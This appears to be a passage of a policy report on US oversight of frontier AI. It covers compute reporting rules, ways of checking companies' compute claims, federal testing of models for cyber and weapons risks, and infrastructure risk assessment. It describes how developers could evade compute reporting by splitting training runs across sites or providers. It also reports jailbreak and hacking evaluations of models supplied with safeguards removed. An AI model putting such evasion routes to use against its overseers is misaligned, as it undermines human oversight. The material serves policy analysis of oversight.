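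Legal secrecy does not stop hackers, and the commenters had a stronger case against the use of email. Under the proposal, companies would have emailed their notifications to BIS, which would have explained later how to submit the detailed answers. SIIA warned that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email provides little protection if an intruder can read the inbox. It recommended an isolated system with strict access controls, perhaps modelled on a portal that CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, uses to collect statements from software suppliers. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. Both trade groups also wanted BIS to collect less, which is the surest protection because hackers could not steal details of a company's defences from BIS if the company had never sent them.

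However, secrecy can make reports less useful. A report about a model that can break into hospital software does little good if it stays in a BIS file. IAPS recommended clear criteria for sharing safety-critical information with other bodies and suggested that BIS could become a clearing house, sorting reports and passing them to those who need them. BIS had experience working with other departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, because it often conducts surveys at their request. But the proposal contained no procedure for sending an urgent finding to another agency or to the company whose software was at risk.

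### Where the rule and the Act stand now

The comment period ended on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order the following January. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces the Commerce Department's spring 2025 agenda, which still lists the AI reporting rule at the "Final Rule Stage". This label means that the next formal step would be a final rule, and a proposal can carry it even if no one is working on that step.

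BIS had not taken that step by the summer of 2026. According to eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition of the regulations, the part on industry surveys ended at section 702.6 on 20 July. The proposed section 702.7 had not been added, and the rule never bound anyone. To revive it, BIS would have to replace the references to the revoked order and would probably need to invite comments again, because AI has changed so much since 2024.

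Section 705 does not depend on Biden's order, but like most of the Act's powers, it is temporary and Congress has to renew it periodically. Recent use suggests that the Act's main powers are in force. In October 2026 the administration announced that it would spend $150 million under the Act to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. In November, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) would survey about 500 manufacturing organisations about obstacles to 3D printing in the defence industry. This evidence is indirect. If section 705 lapsed, BIS could not compel answers under it until Congress renewed it.

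BIS could send AI developers another mandatory survey without finishing the 2024 rule, as long as it still has the power to do so and can connect the questions to the defence industry. It would get only one set of answers, rather than the regular notice of future training runs that the rule was meant to provide.

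## Checking reports against data centres and cloud customers

A company that reports a training run supplies all the numbers itself. It may make an honest mistake, such as multiplying by the wrong peak speed, or it may understate a run that is slightly over the threshold. It may also not report a run at all, which is the hardest case for officials because they have nothing to examine. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the United States, the EU and Britain have all relied on companies' own compute figures, and that none has built an independent technical way to check them.

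Large training runs leave physical and commercial traces. They need a data centre full of chips and a great deal of electricity, and a cloud provider often bills for the computing. Besides developers, the Biden administration wanted information from owners of large computing clusters and from cloud providers whose foreign customers train large models.

### The duty to report large clusters

The cluster duty appears in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the full text of Executive Order 14110. It covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster, even if they only rented the chips out. The owner had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had in total. A cluster counted if it met three conditions:

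- its machines were in a single data centre;
- a network of over 100 gigabits a second (Gbit/s) connected them, directly or through other machines;
- it had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI.

The network matters because the chips in a training run constantly exchange their adjustments to the model. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 810 gigabytes. Sending one copy takes about 65 seconds over a single 100 Gbit/s link and about 22 seconds over a single 300 Gbit/s link. Developers use many links at once and avoid sending full copies, but a warehouse of chips with slow connections is still poorly suited to training a large model in the ordinary way.

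In the rule it proposed in September 2024, BIS raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the words about a single data centre. BIS gave no reason for either change in the Federal Register notice. It may have wanted to leave out clusters built to run finished models, which can use slower networks. Nvidia's H100 servers typically came with 400 Gbit/s links, so the higher threshold would still have covered the main training clusters of the time.

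The proposed text had two gaps that would have made checking harder. It applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, so a company that already owned one could have argued that it had nothing to report, although BIS wrote in its notes that companies that had developed large clusters would have to submit information. The four topics that BIS's questions had to cover also did not include the cluster's location and computing power, which Biden's order required. BIS could have asked for both anyway, and would have needed them for the arithmetic below.

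### Comparing chips with reported runs

An agency that knows how many chips a company has can calculate the most computing the company could have done in a year, subtract the computing used by the runs it reported, and ask what the chips were used for the rest of the time. Chip-days, the number of chips multiplied by the number of days, are a convenient unit because companies already track chip time for billing and planning.

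In this invented example, a company called Tarn has 72,000 H100s and reports one training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, which used all of them for 92 days. The agency asks Tarn to account for the whole year.

| Use of Tarn's chips (invented figures) | Million chip-days |
|---|---|
| Total available in the year | 26.3 |
| Reported training run | 6.6 |
| Serving customers | 11.0 |
| Small experiments | 3.7 |
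| Repairs and idle time | 1.0 |
| Unexplained | 4.0 |

An H100 running at 35% of its 16-bit peak performs about 3 × 10^19 operations a day, so the unexplained time is enough for 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or one more reportable run. Tarn may have hidden a run, or it may just keep poor records of its experiments. The agency can ask Tarn how it used the time, which the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips should show.

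The result depends heavily on utilisation. At 25% instead of 35%, the same 4 million chip-days yield about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If Tarn trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the total could be twice as high. An agency would have to ask about both utilisation and number format, and it could compare the answers with those of other companies that use the same chips.

The comparison can also reveal chips the agency doesn't know about. If Tarn had declared only 20,000 H100s, those chips could have performed about 5.5 × 10^25 operations in 92 days, far too few for the run it reported. Tarn would then have to explain where it got the rest of the computing power. It would most likely have rented additional chips.

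### Foreign customers of American clouds

Reports are harder to check when developers rent chips, because one company owns the hardware and another trains the model. Under the cluster duty, a cloud provider had to declare its hardware but not the customers who used it. Biden partly addressed this by ordering the Commerce Department to propose rules for providers of "infrastructure as a service", companies that rent out computers on which customers install their own software. A provider would have to report any foreign customer that used its machines to train a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers would have to send the same information to the American provider, which would pass it on to the department.

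This duty had a different legal basis from the developers' reports. Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency, and on the emergency over foreign cyber attacks declared in 2015. He also built on Trump's Executive Order 13984 of 19 January 2021, which called for rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities.

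The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. It would have required every American cloud provider to collect its customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. They would have had to report any large training run, along with these customer details.

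The provider would also have had to estimate the number of operations in the run and give its expected start and end dates. Such a report could have alerted officials to a developer they didn't know about, and they could have compared the estimate with any figure the developer gave them. But the duty wouldn't have covered an American company that rented American chips, which is probably the more common case among the leading developers.

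Cloud providers do not normally look at what their customers run, so BIS had to define when a provider "knows" about a training run. Its definition included being aware that a run was highly probable, and officials could infer that awareness if a provider ignored the facts or avoided learning them. A provider that rented 60,000 H100s to one foreign customer for three months would have found it hard to claim it did not know. But BIS had not yet set the technical conditions that would make a model reportable, and it asked for comments on which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model.

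The penalties would have been much heavier than those for developers. The emergency powers law allows criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, compared with $10,000 and one year under the survey regulations.

Industry objected mainly to the identity checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them costly and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale, and urged the government to revise or rescind Trump's 2021 order. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports a concern that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks. These objections have some merit because the identity rules applied to providers of every size. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rules would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The higher number includes every telecommunications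 reseller in the country, and very few of these firms could host a run of 10^26 operations. A separate rule covering only very large rentals would have required far less work and still provided most of the information about AI training.

Akin Gump expected a final rule, but Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed the Commerce Department to propose the AI part. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the whole proposal as not finalised, based on a text collected in March 2025. The revocation did not cover the 2021 order, so the department could still pursue the identity checks under it.

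The 2023 order only required the department to propose reporting rules for cloud providers, and a proposal does not oblige any provider to report. Ansari therefore goes too far in treating the duty as if it had taken effect and concluding that the order showed such reporting to be workable. The records that providers already keep are better evidence.

### What officials could measure today

Ansari examines 20 hardware-level ways of monitoring AI development, verifying companies' claims or enforcing limits, and rates how close each is to practical use. The ratings are one author's reading of the published research, and secret work may be further along. These are the methods most relevant to checking a compute report:

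| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Type of chip, chip-hours, network and power use | Miss private clusters and other providers | Usable now |
| Classifying workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Untested against deliberate disguise | Usable now if customers cooperate |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large cluster is working hard | Other heavy computing looks similar | Usable now for rough checks |
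| Physical inspection | Which chips are on site | Takes many staff and isn't continuous | Usable now |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | An owner might build equipment to fake the signal | Near term |
| Counters built into chips | Operations actually performed | No working tamper-resistant version | Needs research |
| Proof of training | That a particular run produced a model | Methods not yet secure or efficient enough | Needs research |

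Officials can start with billing records, which contain the chip-hours needed for the comparison above and can be used without seeing the customer's data or code. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the threshold. For H100s at 35% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 80 million chip-hours, so a provider might send its first warning at 20 million.

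Classifiers, programs that sort jobs by their pattern of power and network use, have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs flagged as training can be something else if training jobs are rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a year, 200 of them AI training, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It would correctly flag 190 training jobs and wrongly flag 490 others. Officials could use the flags to choose which records to read, but not as proof of a violation.

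Electricity use is most informative for the largest runs. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would go unnoticed in a large data centre. Tarn's 72,000 chips would draw about 100 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. That would be hard to hide from the power company, though meter readings don't show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

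Location checks would help an agency confirm that a declared cluster is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Because the signals can't travel faster than light, a chip whose reply takes 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

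A counter inside the chip would be the most direct check on a company's total. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed those counters to find faults, and an owner with access to the chip's basic software might be able to alter them. According to an estimate Ansari cites, chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure system, and another four years to get it into enough chips. Another method is proof of training, in which the developer would save copies of the model at intervals and an inspector would repeat short sections of the training to see whether they lead from one copy to the next.

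### Training spread over several sites

Biden's definition of a cluster required the machines to be in one data centre, but developers were already training models across several. Google reported in December 2023, just over five weeks after Biden signed the order, that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way. If Tarn divided its 72,000 chips equally between two cities, each half would have a peak of about 7 × 10^19 operations a second even at 8-bit precision, which is below the reporting threshold for a cluster. Tarn would still have to report the training run, but officials would no longer have a hardware figure to check it against.

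The loophole was larger for foreign cloud customers. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the order covered a foreign customer's model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a single-site cluster above the size threshold. A customer that split a run of any size between two sites below the threshold would have been exempt.

BIS partly closed this gap in September 2024 by dropping the single-site condition. Tarn's two halves would have counted as one cluster if a fast enough link joined them. However, the proposed text still referred to "data center networking", and Tarn could have argued that this didn't include a cable between cities. The higher figure of 300 Gbit/s also narrowed the rule by excluding sites with slower links.

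Slow links between sites are becoming less of an obstacle. In the methods Ansari describes, each site trains by itself and only occasionally combines its results with the others. The sites training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, did this every 38 minutes over ordinary internet connections between continents. The model trained on about a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the reporting threshold. Nobody has publicly shown that these methods work at the scale of the leading models.

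A company can also divide a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees a large customer, much as money launderers split deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM's training could have looked like 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Providers would have to share customer records to detect this, which raises privacy and competition concerns. Splitting is simpler to address when a developer owns its chips, because the agency can ask how many chips the company has across all sites and make the same comparison.

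### Inspectors and insiders

BIS did not propose routine visits, although section 705 of the Defense Production Act allows inspections. An inspector could count the chips in a sample of rows and compare job logs with electricity bills, and surprise visits would make it risky to keep false records. Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits whose highest level adds short-notice inspections, continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips. The scale's creators say that level isn't yet feasible. An auditor could meet the Illinois law's requirements without recalculating any training run.

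Employees may know about a training run that doesn't appear in any outside record, or know that the company left a long round of reinforcement learning out of its compute total. IAPS recommended a voluntary reporting channel for employees, but the proposed rule did not include one. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at frontier developers, mainly staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That group may not include the engineers who schedule jobs on the cluster, who would be the first to notice a false compute figure.

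## Which federal agencies receive and test

Officials can use an accurate compute figure to decide which model to look at, but no single federal agency has all the expertise needed to test it. BIS collected the companies' answers in 2024, but its experience is in export controls and industry surveys. CAISI, also part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, spies on foreign networks and protects the government's most sensitive ones, so it knows how the best attackers work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, looks after the country's nuclear weapons and has staff who know which facts would help someone build one. Homeland Security assesses threats to infrastructure and, with the Energy Department, the misuse of AI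 for CBRN weapons.

### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) divided the testing among these agencies on 24 October 2024. The AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, would lead unclassified tests for cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. Other agencies would run the classified tests. Developers took part voluntarily, and the memorandum gave nobody the right to demand a model for testing.

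| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 |
| NSA | Build the capability for rapid classified tests of help with cyber attacks | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy, mainly through NNSA | Seek to build the same for nuclear and radiological risks | 21 February 2025 |
| Energy | Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 |
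| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | 22 May 2025 |
| Energy | Start a pilot project able to run those tests | 21 July 2025 |
| Homeland Security | Help interpret chemical and biological results and advise on safeguards | Ongoing |

Biden gave the Energy Department the most specific instructions. NNSA had to complete its first evaluations within 30 days of receiving a model at the right classification level. It had to test the model largely unmodified and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning that might make it more dangerous, since anyone who stole the weights could do the same. Each year the department had to report to the President on its findings, whether anything needed correcting, and whether its test methods were adequate. The institute had to send a similar report.

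All these deadlines fell after Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's executive order that day but left the memorandum formally in force for another 16 months. The agencies may still have missed the deadlines, and a classified test capability would leave little public evidence.

### What NSPM-11 changed

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls Biden's version outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

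The new memorandum is mostly about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. Trump addressed it to 15 senior officials, not including the Secretary of Commerce, and it doesn't mention CAISI. It has no equivalent of the old testing schedule, the annual reports to the President or the duty to share results with Commerce. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may contain some of these provisions.

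NSPM-11 instead gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA until 3 October 2026 to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, help with vetting employees and better security for data centres. The agencies must coordinate their contacts with companies only "when practicable". The NSA and the intelligence director also had to submit standard test methods by the same date, though the methods seem intended mainly for AI systems the government uses.

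CAISI is still supposed to be the industry's main contact for testing, but its authority for that role comes from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 three days before NSPM-11. Under the order, the NSA helps run the classified benchmark used to determine which models the voluntary review covers, while CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has a consultative role. The Congressional Research Service found that the order did not make clear which organisations should do the technical work or with what resources.

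### One test result on its way through the government

Suppose the imaginary company Tarn has an agreement with the institute while the 2024 memorandum is in force. On 1 September, Tarn gives the institute its new model with the refusals removed. By 10 September, the institute has confirmed that the model can break into a common type of server software in about one in five attempts.

The institute must then share its feedback with the President's national security adviser, Tarn and other agencies "as appropriate". It has no fixed deadline, except that Tarn should hear about the risks and possible safeguards before release. The institute decides to involve the NSA, which finishes its tests on 25 September and finds that the same method works on equipment in power stations. The NSA has 30 days, until 25 October, to share this with the institute. If Tarn releases the model on 1 October as planned,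 the warning can reach the institute more than three weeks after the release without anyone missing a deadline.

The memorandum was clearest about how findings would reach the developer. If any agency decided that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would send the developer the finding and any recommended safeguards. But the testing provisions made nobody responsible for telling the power companies or the maker of the server software. CISA had to keep applying the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure, and several agencies were to publish general advice on known AI threats. CISA could have used its ordinary powers to send operators a specific warning, but only if someone had told it about the test.

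The 30-day rule also left out reports to BIS, because it covered agencies that conducted or paid for tests, and BIS only collected results from companies. BIS would therefore not have had to forward Tarn's own red-team results to the institute, although both offices belonged to the same department.

Executive Order 14409 may provide the missing route to infrastructure operators. It instructed the Treasury, the National Cyber Director (the President's adviser on cybersecurity policy), the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities by 2 July 2026. However, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

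### Where classification stops a warning

The 2024 memorandum's duty to share results was subject to the rules on classified information. The NSA's finding about power stations might reveal which weaknesses the agency knows about or how it discovered them. The NSA could describe the test to institute staff with security clearances, but those staff might only be able to tell Tarn's engineers to make the model less useful for attacking industrial equipment. The engineers couldn't repeat the test to see whether their fix had worked, so they would have to send the model back and wait for it to be tested again.

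Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons is even more difficult because the government treats information about their design as secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, even if a private person worked it out. A model's correct answer could therefore be classified, in which case the testers couldn't simply send the company a transcript.

Infrastructure operators have a similar problem, because a small hospital or water company is unlikely to employ anyone with a security clearance. The agency could write an unclassified warning at the same time as its classified report. The warning could tell operators to update a certain product by Friday without explaining how the NSA learned of the flaw. Attackers could still learn from the warning where to look, so the agency would first have to make sure an update exists.

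Better testing technology could solve part of this. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes a project that CAISI began in March with the nonprofit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. In principle, an agency could put secret questions to a model without showing them to the company or taking a copy of the weights. Officials would still have to decide how much of the result they could release.

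### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

The institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In 2025, Lutnick presented its new name, CAISI, as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that its main work stayed largely the same. CAISI still tests models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

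On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI now has agreements with every major American frontier developer, though Meta is not among them. CAISI can test models before and after release and do joint research with the companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and that the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

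CAISI also convenes the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the institute set up in November 2024. Its first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and carry out red-team exercises together. According to NIST, evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

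The taskforce is a sensible way around some of the missing hand-offs. If an NSA specialist is present when Tarn's model breaks into a server, the NSA doesn't have to wait for a report. But participation is optional, and nothing in NIST's description requires a member to warn a software maker or a power company. The taskforce also depends on CAISI's ability to keep bringing the agencies together, because NSPM-11 doesn't mention it.

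### What a review produces

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released. Few of the results have been made public. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. On a set of 40 public hacking exercises, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best other model tested. Officials can use such a figure to compare a new model with older ones, but not to determine how much a real attacker would gain or whether the company should delay the release.

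In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to test the models because their weights are public. The result also suited an administration that wanted customers to buy American.

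CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. Confidential tests can still help the developer and other agencies, but outside researchers can't check CAISI's methods, and those methods need work. The story quotes Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, on the problem of looking only at the end result. An agent that books the right flight may seem to have succeeded even if the record of its steps would reveal a serious mistake.

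### Money, staff and directors

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to La Nación. At the 2024 prices used earlier, the computing for Tarn's training run alone would cost $140 million. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for chips. CAISI therefore depends on developers for access to their models, and on other agencies for much of the expertise it lacks.

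CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days into the job. Tom's Hardware reports that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company. Such ties are a hard problem for any testing agency, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models learned about them at the companies that build them. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST is now acting director.

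CISA is much larger. It had 2,540 employees according to a Homeland Security plan for the 2025 government shutdown, down from roughly 3,300 at the start of that year. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency on 12 November 2026, along with protections for its staffing. A week later, senators questioned Trump's nominee to lead CISA about proposed cuts to its budget and staff, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. But CISA has to protect federal networks and help thousands of infrastructure operators, so it's hard to tell from its total budget how many people it can spare to interpret an AI test.

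### CAISI and the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, who has since lost his job. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these sources are anonymous, but they describe the same shift toward the White House.

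Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the President could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, and altered findings would be harder to detect now that publication has ended. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, so Congress has not given its staff a protected role they could cite if asked to change a result. By November its name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI.

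The President's AI task force is another point of contact for companies. Trump assigned it to coordinate the government's dealings with AI developers and infrastructure operators, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The four leaders he named come from the intelligence director's office, the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the federal personnel office, and none comes from Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security.

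### One entry point or several

A developer has good reasons to prefer a single entry point, since it can negotiate one agreement and the government tests one version of the model. Each additional agency that holds a copy of the model without safeguards gives thieves another target. One office that sees all the results may also notice a combination of risks that specialists working separately would miss, such as a model that is fairly good at both biology and hacking laboratory computers.

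A civilian entry point can also keep working when a company is in a dispute with the military. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, but Anthropic still renegotiated its agreement with CAISI. It might have been less willing to give a model without safeguards to the NSA, which belongs to the department it was fighting in court. The NSA also wants flaws it can use against foreign networks, so a company might wonder whether the agency would report every flaw a model found. NSPM-11 addresses such disputes only from the government's side. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year, including for tests.

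The main arguments for direct contact with specialists are speed and knowledge. An NNSA physicist can ask the developer a follow-up question the same day, while a message sent through CAISI may lose important details. A single office can also become a bottleneck, especially one with $10 million a year and no permanent director, because every test may have to wait when it loses staff.

The best arrangement is probably a single agreement under which specialists from several agencies test the model in one secure place. CAISI's agreements already allow something close to this. The government would still need to add a deadline shorter than the old 30 days for urgent findings, and name an official who must get an unclassified warning to the people whose systems are at risk.

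Under Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, MeriTalk reports, the Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would receive the models, along with information about their training, safety tests and planned release. The reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber attacks. The NSA is an unusual choice to judge biology, so it would need help from the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The bill allows only 30 days for a review, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

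## How Homeland Security assesses risks to critical infrastructure

When a test shows that a model can break into a certain kind of server software, officials still need to know which hospitals and water plants run that software and what would happen if it failed. Biden assigned this work to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Section 4.3 of his 2023 executive order set up a yearly review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, separate from the reports that developers sent to the Commerce Department. Federal agencies are known to have completed only one round of reviews before Trump revoked the order.

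### The yearly sector assessments

The federal government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, dams, and food and agriculture. Each sector has at least one Sector Risk Management Agency, a federal department or agency responsible for its security. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers water, for example, and the Treasury covers banks. Nine departments and agencies have this role. DHS covers 11 sectors by MeriTalk's count, some jointly with another department.

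The Biden administration gave these agencies, and others that regulate infrastructure, 90 days to send the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of AI risks in their sectors, and required a new one at least once a year after that. Each assessment had to cover how using AI might make a system more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyber attacks, and how to reduce those dangers. The administration encouraged independent regulators to contribute but did not require it.

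CISA coordinated the work to make sure it covered risks that cross sectors. For example, a water plant can't pump without electricity, and it may depend on the same software supplier as the power company. In November 2023, CISA held a workshop for the agencies, then sent them a template and a list of risk categories.

DHS had 180 days from the date of the order to write safety guidelines for the companies and local authorities that run infrastructure. Once DHS finished them, the White House had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making some or all of the guidelines mandatory. DHS published them in late April 2024, so the White House's deadline fell in late December, about four weeks before Trump revoked the order.

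### No route for red-team results

Biden listed the protection of critical infrastructure among the purposes of the developers' reports, but did not specify in his order how their red-team results would reach the people who assessed risks to that infrastructure. Developers reported to Commerce while the sector agencies reported to DHS, and neither provision required officials to compare the two sets of reports. Commerce also did not have to consult DHS about the reporting thresholds.

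It was almost impossible for the first year's sector assessments to use BIS's survey results, because BIS sent developers its first survey only three days before the assessments were due. A later round could have used them. If the imaginary company Tarn had reported that its model could break into a common type of server software, BIS could have told the EPA which type, and the EPA could have asked water companies how many of them used it. BIS would not have needed to share any of Tarn's secrets, but someone there would have had to think of telling the EPA.

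Biden's order also gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could produce output that threatens critical infrastructure, among other dangers, and let it involve other sector agencies. The test results might have informed the yearly assessments, but the order did not make them part of those assessments either.

### The 2024 guidelines and framework

The guidelines that DHS published on 29 April 2024 sort the risks into three categories, as the news site ClearanceJobs describes. Applied to a water company, they might look like this:

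- **Attacks using AI.** A criminal uses a model to write a convincing email that tricks a plant operator into giving away a password.
- **Attacks on AI systems.** An intruder feeds false sensor readings to the software that sets the chlorine dose.
- **Failures of design or implementation.** The same software sets the wrong dose after a storm because nobody tested it on muddy water.

Red-team tests of the most advanced models are mainly relevant to the first category. The other two depend more on which systems the water company has installed and how well it understands them. For example, a model that can't hack can still contaminate a town's water with too much chlorine if an engineer connects it to the chlorine pumps without limiting the dose.

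The guidelines recommend four steps, which DHS took from NIST's framework for managing AI risks, according to Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024). An operator should decide who is responsible for AI risks ("govern"), find out where it uses AI and what could go wrong ("map"), test and track the risks ("measure"), and deal with the most serious ones first ("manage").

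DHS also drew on CISA's analysis of the sector assessments. The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI and reported that their sectors were mostly using it for tasks that were already partly automated. They consistently expected attackers to use AI to extend existing methods of attack.

In November 2024 DHS added a framework that divides responsibility among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes the framework as voluntary, with recommendations tailored to each group. Under the framework, developers should test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that pose a heightened risk to infrastructure, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure*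 (2024).

This brought model tests and infrastructure into one document, which Biden's order had not done. But developers could ignore the recommendations, and even those that followed them did not have to send their results to DHS or to a water company. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said it was up to companies to adopt the practices.

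DHS wrote the framework with guidance from its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which first met in May 2024, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*. Biden had ordered DHS to create the Board to advise on security, resilience and incident response. Its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, so DHS could hear directly from the developers with the most relevant test results. However, the Board was advisory and could not demand those results.

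### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

DHS has long treated the risk of an attack as a combination of three things. Threat is how likely it is that someone capable will try. Vulnerability is how likely the attempt is to succeed, and consequence is how much harm it would do. In the simplest version, analysts multiply them:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Millbrook, an invented water company, has engineers who log in from home through the type of server software that Tarn's model can attack. Before the model exists, analysts put the chance of a serious attack by a capable group at 2% a year. They think such an attack would succeed 30% of the time, and that a successful one would cost $20 million in repairs, emergency water and illness. On average, Millbrook would lose 0.02 × 0.3 × $20 million, or $120,000 a year.

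Then Tarn's red team reports that its model breaks into this software about one time in five. The analysts decide that more groups could now mount a serious attack, so they raise the threat from 2% to 6%. Millbrook's equipment and the number of people who drink its water haven't changed, so the other two terms stay the same and the expected loss triples to $360,000 a year.

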